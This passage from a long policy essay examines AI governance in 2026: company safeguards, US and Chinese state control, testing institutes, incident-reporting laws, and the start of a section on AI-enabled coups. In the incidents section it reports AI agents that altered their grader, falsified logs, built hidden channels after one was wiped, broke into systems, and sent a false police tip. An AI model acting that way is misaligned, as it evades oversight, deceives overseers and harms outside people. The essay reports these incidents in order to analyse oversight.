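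Mowshowitz's view that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough fits this record better than either side's slogans. Anthropic has given up revenue and time for safety several times, but it has also removed the promise that would have required the largest sacrifice.

### Telling a binding safeguard from a removable one

A useful first check is who can change a company's safeguards, and by what vote. Executives can usually rewrite a policy with the board's approval. Changing the charter requires a shareholder vote, which offers little protection if one group holds most of the votes. In Delaware, a simple majority of shareholders has been enough to end a company's public benefit status since 2020, unless its charter requires a larger majority. xAI, which is registered in Nevada, gave up its public benefit status without announcing it publicly, and reporters found out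 more than a year later.

Who can enforce a safeguard matters just as much. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Someone harmed by a careless release could sue over the harm but couldn't demand that the directors respect the mission. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general are stronger in this respect, if the officials have the will and expertise to enforce them.

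The next thing to check is what the overseers can learn without management's help. Under Anthropic's earlier charter, the trust received advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That is more useful than a general right to advice. Overseers with their own technical staff, or a direct line to the company's internal evaluators, could question what executives tell them. The trust agreement and the related voting agreement would show much of this, and a reader can look for both among the documents attached to the share filing. Empty seats are also worth checking, because they are easy to announce and can shift a majority.

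The strongest evidence that a company has stayed careful is a case where its overseers blocked something the owners wanted and the decision lasted. OpenAI's board made such a decision in 2023, but it was reversed after five days. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had never publicly shown that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust would answer that complaint if it delayed a profitable release for three months and kept its directors, staff and compute afterwards.

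## Estimate how far governments will take control

A company's founders can sometimes outvote or ignore its internal overseers, but they can't ignore their government. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models three days after releasing them. Anthropic's trustees and shareholders had no say. The department did not decide what Anthropic should train its next model to do. Governments can also gain the power to decide that, but they usually need different laws.

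### A scale of state control

The table lists the main ways a government can take control, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the powers each needs under American law.

| Form of control | Legal power needed | What officials can decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying and contract terms | Ordinary purchasing law | How the government uses a model, and which suppliers lose its business |
| Voluntary testing | None, if the developer agrees | What to test for, and what to warn the developer about |
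| Licensing | A law from Congress | Which models a developer may release, and on what conditions |
| Export controls | Existing export law | Which foreigners may have a model, or the chips to run it |
| Part ownership | A deal with the company, and public money | Whatever the shares' votes and vetoes allow |
| Full takeover | A law from Congress, and fair payment to the owners | Everything, including training goals |
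| State-built project | Money from Congress | Everything about the state's own models, but nothing about anyone else's |

The details of an arrangement can matter more than its type. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In June it had obtained a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some plant closures.

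Licensing is the most legally disputed form of control. Just Security argues that a president can't create compulsory licensing unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorizes it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without that authority. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech and wants free-speech protections in any licensing scheme. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Export controls can still help after a developer publishes its weights, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, warns that they work only if they target the right chokepoints.

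One legal precedent counts against a full government takeover. In 1952 President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress had not authorised it. The Defense Production Act, passed during the same war, lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. A president might use it to claim computing time, but it doesn't obviously let officials choose a model's training goals.

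People who want the government to build advanced AI itself often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress could pay for a similar AI project, but the project would probably have to rent or requisition chips from the big cloud companies, which have AI models of their own.

### The dispute over military use

The first big conflict of 2026 was over contract terms. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, this effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the dispute was still before two federal courts in April.

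Other developers were more willing. OpenAI signed a contract for work on classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 1 May The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, had agreed to put their AI on military networks for "lawful operational use".

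A buyer who can't agree terms with a seller normally goes elsewhere. Here the government also tried to take away some of Anthropic's other customers, so it gained some of the power of a regulator through a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted more caution than the government about both uses, so the pressure favoured less caution. Officials can fairly reply that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights. But "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has made few rules, as with autonomous weapons.

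### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April led the government to focus on public releases. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

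The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, or if the criteria were too narrow or the review too short. A company could also use an unreleased model to automate its own research without telling the government, because the review comes before a release to outsiders. An intelligence explosion would probably begin this way. A model that was excellent at AI research but only average at hacking might never qualify for review.

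Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) mentions news reports that a company and the federal government had found a way around some of the safeguards. Both models returned on 1 July.

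This required no new law, because Congress had already let the department control exports of sensitive technology. The main export-control law also exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and court review, so a company has few ways to contest them quickly. If the safeguards were easy to get around, the government was more careful than Anthropic on this occasion, but the government published too little evidence for outsiders to judge.

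On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the case as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

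### Why critics call this licensing

The US government has no formal licensing system for AI models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, argues that it has one in practice. Adam Conner set out his reasoning in August for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argued that the government sets the standards a model must meet, has a say in who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. In his view, the government's action against Anthropic implicitly threatens any developer that refuses to take part, so participation is voluntary in name only.

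Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows its requirements. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, though it notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

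The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and in early November The Information reported that it was still refusing to release details. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer would know what it had to prove and how to appeal. Secret rules make favouritism easier. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials naming one political party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and excluding the other's. Officials could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

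Licensing seems a fair description of what happened in June and July, but there were only two cases. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so its case doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would add independent audits and security tests. Such a law could make state control both stronger and fairer.

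### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next step was much gentler. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review reports from both. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says companies are also supposed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and prevent them from hacking other systems.

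The accord sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The accord gives officials almost nothing to decide, although its text notes that Congress might later turn the promises into law. It left in place the export powers the government had used in June.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its co-leaders include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's research chief. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

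Trump's announcement gave the group no legal powers of its own, but its leaders can use their agencies' powers. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that the group's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans. An official who wanted to delay a release would therefore have to argue against one of the group's two goals.

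New names for AI and AI offices are weaker evidence of government control than new powers over AI. *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026) reports that in November the Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Trump had already told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### China's control over its developers

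China began licensing public AI services earlier, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes this as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may generate.

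That is a fair description of the rules for public chatbots, but the Measures exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore automate its research with an unreleased model without breaking the formal rules, which have the same gap as the American order.

The Chinese state has many other powers, though. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work. In 2020 the government restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. The next year, a state-backed investor took 1% of a major subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and gained a board seat. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares, days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised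 them in public. Chinese leaders could probably take command of an AI company faster than American ones could, and its owners would have little chance of stopping them in court.

So far, though, they have mostly encouraged companies to develop openly and deploy quickly. They strictly control political content, but not every dangerous ability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. Moonshot still published its weights. A state can have great power over its developers but use little of it for the precautions a careful group would want.

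### States that only buy access

Most governments have no frontier developer to control, which leaves them in a weak position. In the June withdrawal, businesses and governments in allied countries lost both models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Customers outside the US and China can buy from suppliers in either country, but in both cases a foreign government can cut off the supply.

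Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these states negotiate guarantees of access, share computing resources with their neighbours, train more specialists, keep improving basic cyber security and run models on computers in their own countries. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever happens abroad. But it still depends on others for the next model, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so using them could bring pressure from Washington.

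Some of these governments have leverage of their own. Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories, and the Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Either government could slow every frontier developer by withholding chips or machines, but this would seriously harm its own economy and its relations with the United States. The European Union can also set conditions for selling models in its market. None of these powers would let a government decide what a developer trains or how it uses a model privately, so these governments can't easily make the leading developers more careful.

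### Whether public control would be more careful

*Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that its chief executive shouldn't command such a powerful weapon. A government has military-grade security, and courts and a legislature can check it. It also has no investors to repay, so it could accept a long delay.

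A takeover could also end the race between American companies. In the race model, the leader can set its safety no higher than its lead divided by its rival's enmity. If one American company leads another by 0.1 and the follower's enmity is 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If the government merged the two, the nearest rival might be a Chinese project 0.3 behind. With an enmity of 1, the limit would be 0.3, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 70%. But if the merged project led by only 0.2, the limit would still be 0.2 and the chance of disaster would stay at 80%.

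High enmity is plausible in a race between states. Trump says there will be no "second place" between America and China, and a US government takeover might convince Chinese leaders that they face a military project. The model also doesn't guarantee that officials would use a longer lead to improve safety. They might use it to go faster, particularly if they understood the dangers less well than the engineers. A head of government could also use the AI to stay in power.

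Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both outright nationalisation and the "soft" kind, in which the government takes shares or part of the profits. Thierer objects to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and to reported preliminary talks between Trump officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes. He thinks markets discover which ideas work, while officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

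This argument is stronger on innovation than on safety. More companies and ideas may well produce better products, but in most of the race models more competitors also mean less caution. Thierer's worry about freedom and political pressure is more relevant here. The James Madison Institute similarly argues that testing before release puts officials between a company and its revenue, where they can demand concessions unrelated to safety. The dispute over military uses of Claude shows that the government is willing to put heavy pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate.

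Half-ownership by a government would probably change little by itself. With half the profits, the government would earn more if AI developed faster, so it would have the same reason to hurry as other shareholders. Half-ownership would make AI safer only if the shares came with a veto over dangerous training and the officials in charge were willing to use it.

So far, the US government has been stricter than Anthropic about who could use Fable and Mythos, but less strict about military uses. It has also promised not to slow development. A takeover by this administration would therefore probably put less careful people in control of Anthropic. It might put more careful people in control of a company whose founder saw no danger and had nobody to overrule him. Rules for every developer would leave today's owners in charge, but could require the careless ones to meet a minimum standard.

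### How far the United States is likely to go

There is perhaps an 85% chance that at the end of 2028 the US government will still influence when and to whom companies release their best models. It already has the legal tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed a release because of the government. The chance of a law requiring approval before release by then is lower, at about 25%. Trump opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked, but a serious AI accident could change that quickly.

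There is perhaps a 30% chance that the government will own shares in a leading developer by that date. Officials have reportedly discussed it, and the Intel deal is a precedent. A full takeover is much less likely, at 5 to 10%, because it would need approval from Congress or a very broad reading of emergency powers, and buying out the owners would cost far more than Anthropic raised in its share sale. The chance that a state-built project will have produced the world's best model by then is around 3%.

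These are rough judgements, and the outcomes can overlap. The estimate for a government takeover depends most on how fast AI improves. If one company automated nearly all of its research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, officials might see it as a military power, and the chance of a takeover could be several times higher. Otherwise, companies will probably keep choosing what to train, while officials influence who gets access to it. Precautions in training would then still depend on how careful each company is.

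### Signs that a state is moving up the scale

In contracts, the clearest sign of government control would be a government punishing a supplier outside the contract, as the US did with its "supply chain risk" label. For testing, the scope and length of reviews are more informative than whether they are called "voluntary". The American scheme would become much stronger if officials asked for the 90 days in the rejected draft, or began to test models' ability to do AI research as well as to hack.

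Licensing would be firmly in place if a developer publicly refused a request to delay a model and the government stopped the release anyway. Export controls deserve attention when they apply to a developer's own staff. The June directive covered foreigners living in the United States, and many AI researchers are foreign. If officials strictly enforced such a rule inside laboratories, they would be deciding who may build a model as well as who may use it.

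If a government buys shares in an AI company, the voting rights and vetoes that come with them matter more than the number of shares. Before a government takes over a company, we would expect it to claim much of the company's compute by order, give most of its researchers security clearances, and station officials permanently in its laboratory. A state-built project would be hard to hide, because the government would need to buy or requisition hundreds of thousands of chips and hire researchers from the same few companies.

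China's leaders can act without a public law, so one of the best signs there would be companies suddenly ceasing to publish open weights, especially if several stopped in the same month. New limits on foreign travel for their senior researchers would be another. In either country, the most important step would be requiring companies to get permission before training a model or using it for their own research, because officials would then have a say before the model could help build its successor.

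## Judge whether governments know enough to use that control

Officials with the power to approve or forbid a model can use that power well only if they can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Otherwise, even with good intentions, they may stop the wrong model or approve one that a careful developer would have held back. To avoid this, they need governance capacity, meaning the knowledge, staff, legal powers and speed to oversee AI developers. These are easiest to judge separately, because a public body can be strong in one and lack another entirely.

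### Six parts of governance capacity

Three public bodies do much of the official work on frontier models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) is the American testing centre and belongs to the Commerce Department. AISI does similar work for the British government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the largest models under the EU's AI Act.

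| Part | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff | Total staff less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary, and interrupted for 17 days this autumn | Can demand access to models on the EU market, but has little hold over purely internal ones |
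| Companies' duty to report to it | None | None | Serious incidents |
| Power to act on findings | None of its own | None of its own | The Commission can restrict a model and fine its developer |
| Speed | Tested Anthropic's models days before the June withdrawal | Often tests before release | Was asking about July's break-in at Hugging Face by mid-October |
| Independence from companies | Needs their consent | Needs their goodwill | Doesn't need their consent |

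CAISI is short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's total this year at $15 million, including money from a two-year loan, and AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI has $80–90 million a year. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the jobs the administration's AI plan gives CAISI.

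The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer, though CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI doesn't lack talent. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

In both countries, access to models depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with CAISI since 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI this May. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) explains that AISI's access also depends on the US government's goodwill. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed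 them. AISI regained access after 17 days, which is a long gap when a review before release may last only 30 days.

Even with access to a model, outside testers, including government institutes, also often see less of it than the developer's own staff do, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out. The paper proposes counting an hour of testing in full only if the tester is independent and can examine the model's weights and inner workings. An hour with only the ordinary interface would count as 0.2 hours, though these values are placeholders.

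### Whether anybody listens to the testers

In June, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market, and CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which the tests counted for little. No federal official or company is legally required to heed CAISI. So the government may have been cautious without being well informed when it restricted Mythos and Fable.

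CAISI has since become harder for outsiders to judge. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The ban can't have been complete, because assessments of two Chinese models still came out in July. But by August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The voluntary testing rules also remained secret.

In October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own science and cyber advisers. The official reason, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told ABC News that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics fear that the White House could tone down its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because working closely with the president's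 advisers would make testers harder to ignore but also easier to pressure. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether the findings had been toned down.

In Britain, technical advice has reached the head of government more directly. Appearing before a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read out AISI's conclusion that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI as believing this while remaining "highly uncertain". Burnham could repeat the warning accurately, but he has no legal power to make an American developer act on it.

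### What the law makes developers disclose

The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents, so three states have written their own laws. The California and New York laws put most of their duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's stricter rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

| Law | In force | What developers must disclose | Deadline for incidents | Maximum fine |
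| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notice of very large models, technical documents on request, and serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

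Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to pass an independent audit every year, which no other state does. The EU's code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, turns "undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum fine equals about ten minutes of revenue in California and about 11 days of revenue in the EU. A developer that expected to lose a big customer if it disclosed might find California's fine well worth paying, although being caught would also damage its reputation.

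Two of these rules let officials learn what a company is doing before it releases anything. The EU requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. California's summaries of risks from internal use matter even more, because an intelligence explosion could begin before any release. Mehta considers internal use among the least governed parts of the industry, and California's rule only partly changes that, because developers assess these risks themselves.

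The American reports also go to the wrong people. California's developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's law gives oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. The federal government's best testers work at CAISI, but neither they nor the federal bureau that enforces export controls can require the reports. California may share its reports with the federal government but doesn't have to.

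### Who knew what in the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that even a developer can be late to understand what its own systems are doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) retells the findings of a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. In May, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in internal training and tests. They rebuilt the service that the agents had been misusing and wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another message board.

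The agents also altered the program that graded them, falsified logs of their own activity and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI learned how serious the May traffic had been only through an audit in July. METR's report followed in late August and the UN panel's on 21 September. By mid-October, according to press reports, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, perhaps within weeks.

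Anthropic had also missed incidents in its own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 test records and at first found three cases, later four, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On 9 October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

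The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had received the tip but couldn't know that an AI had invented it. Anthropic had the records that would have explained it but hadn't yet noticed the problem. Even a government with full legal power over Anthropic would have been no better informed that summer unless its own staff had been reading those records.

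New York's 72-hour deadline would therefore have made little difference. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an incident. Replacing California's 15-day reporting deadline with New York's would cut the total delay from 75 days to 63. Keeping California's deadline but noticing the incident in ten days rather than 60 would cut it to 25.

California's law might not have covered either company's incidents anyway. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. A false tip almost certainly falls outside the definition. In Europe, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. But officials most need to hear about near misses like these, because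 they give warning before anybody is hurt. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades for the same reason.

### The argument of *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can stop AI development, whatever speed people think is right. They argue that different groups now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build and decide, evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Each company or country can slow itself but not the others, so each goes faster than it thinks wise.

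They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organization can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop which someone has used or tested.

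One proposal for outside checks is to place a team inside each laboratory, with an employee's level of access, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators this level of access. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor also has pay that the bank can't cut off and a series of escalating powers, up to issuing an order. They think a contract could already give the team authority to halt those actions, and a law could make that authority last.

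They also want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The risk is that reviews fall further and further behind, which they call review debt. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and one team needs four months to review each. The first review ends four months after its model is finished. The fourth ends seven months after its model is finished, when the company has already built two newer ones. Even if the team does excellent work, it may have no influence on the latest model.

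Their account understates what governments can already do. They write that an outsider can warn but "cannot stop anything" at most laboratories, but the US government had stopped two releases in June, and the Commission has had the power to restrict models since August. Both powers mostly apply when a company offers a model to others, so their claim is much stronger for training and internal use. Their history of banking also shows that legal power isn't enough. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023.

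For now, they ask only for publication, which a company can do alone. Publishing a rule would take little effort and make later excuses harder. But the same executives would still set the pace, and they could withdraw a published rule as easily as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

### What governments know that companies don't

Governments often know more than companies about the people who might misuse or steal AI models, though companies know more about the models themselves. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is preparing to steal a model's weights, which no safety test would reveal. Officials can also combine reports from many victims. Burnham told the committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and no single developer could have counted them.

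Some dangerous knowledge is secret by law, so a company may not know which answers about nuclear weapons are correct and can't easily test whether its chatbot gives useful help with one. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for such conversations. Government lawyers also know what the state can compel, and the attorneys general who obtained promises from OpenAI in 2025 were not experts in machine learning.

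Companies can misjudge their own products too. Engineers at OpenAI saw part of the warning in May and missed what it meant, and AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Outsiders can catch problems without understanding a model better than its developer does, because they may test for something different or have no bonus that depends on the launch date.

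This makes governments better informed than a comparison of budgets suggests, especially about cyberattacks, weapons and theft. It helps less with alignment, because intelligence services have no secret knowledge of how to tell whether a superintelligence shares our goals. Mehta also notes that CAISI's evaluations concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. A model that was dangerous mainly because it was good at AI research might therefore get less attention.

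### Hiring from the industry and losing people to it

The quickest way for a government to gain expertise is to hire people who have it. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining AISI, and AISI recruited its chief scientist and research director from a small community that includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In September the British government made Leung AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI hired these people while paying less than the private sector, which shows that some experts will accept lower pay to do this work.

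A government can't rely on that for every post. If an experienced researcher cost $500,000 a year, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 30 and leave nothing for compute. The House science committee has backed a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise about $20 million, enough for 40 researchers (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An earlier draft bill's $100 million would pay for 200, though it would be hard to find that many willing people.

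Turnover wastes some of this money. If researchers stay for two years on average and each vacancy takes six months to fill, a fifth of the posts are empty at any time. CAISI's directors have left faster than that. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration dislikes Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Hiring from a frontier developer gave CAISI the expertise it needed, but the people it advises lost trust in it. Burns's successor resigned within months, and CAISI has had no permanent director since.

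Matt Clifford, a technology investor, moved the other way, from government to Anthropic. He had helped the British government organise its first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up AISI, and later wrote its plan for using AI across the economy. Such a move takes contacts and detailed knowledge of how ministers decide from government to a company, which can use them to argue against rules as well as to follow them. Officials who hope for a similar job may also be more lenient with companies that might hire them.

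One move doesn't show that anybody softened a decision, and Anthropic may have gained somebody who can explain the government's worries from inside. But losing an adviser hurts a small public body more than a company, because the adviser may be the only person there who understood a subject, and the company can outbid the government for a replacement. Making officials wait before joining a developer would protect the government's independence but deter some of the people it most needs. Better pay and longer fixed terms seem safer, because they reduce departures without making the job less attractive.

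### Which ignorance governments can cure quickly

Officials can fill some gaps in knowledge within weeks because someone already has the missing information. The White House could publish its testing rules and let CAISI publish its reports again. Under their present agreements, developers could tell CAISI and AISI about near misses. They could also let both bodies read test records directly, which would reduce two-month delays more than another deadline would.

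A shortage of testers takes months to fix. Governments can borrow staff from universities, pay evaluators such as METR, and share tools. Several countries' institutes, including the American one, already use AISI's free testing software. Britain announced further measures in October. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

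New legal duties can take a year or two to become enforceable. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, two years before the Commission could fine a developer of general-purpose models. If AI's abilities double every four to eight months, they grow 8- to 64-fold in two years. Laws that name particular tests will probably be out of date when they take effect, but a duty to give inspectors access should stay useful for longer.

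Companies and governments lack some of the same knowledge, and nobody can supply it quickly. AISI told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. More staff could help find such evidence, but a government that took over a laboratory tomorrow would face the same uncertainty as the people it replaced. It could still act carefully by waiting, if its leaders understood that the evidence was missing.

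It is also hard to make leaders listen. CAISI could triple its staff and still have no say in a decision like June's. If the US government had to judge a dangerous new model next month, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the best available technical evidence would determine its decision. More money alone would raise that chance only slightly. A law requiring officials to publish CAISI's findings and explain any decision that went against them would probably raise it more.

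## Assess whether a small group could seize power with AI

A leader who ignores expert advice still needs other people to carry out decisions. Officials can stall, soldiers can refuse an order, and employees can resign or talk to a reporter. This has limited even rulers who answered to no court or voter. If AI systems did these people's work, a small group might take and keep control of a company or a country with almost no one else's consent.

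### Why rulers have always needed other people

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes two main kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades before its leaders did this, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

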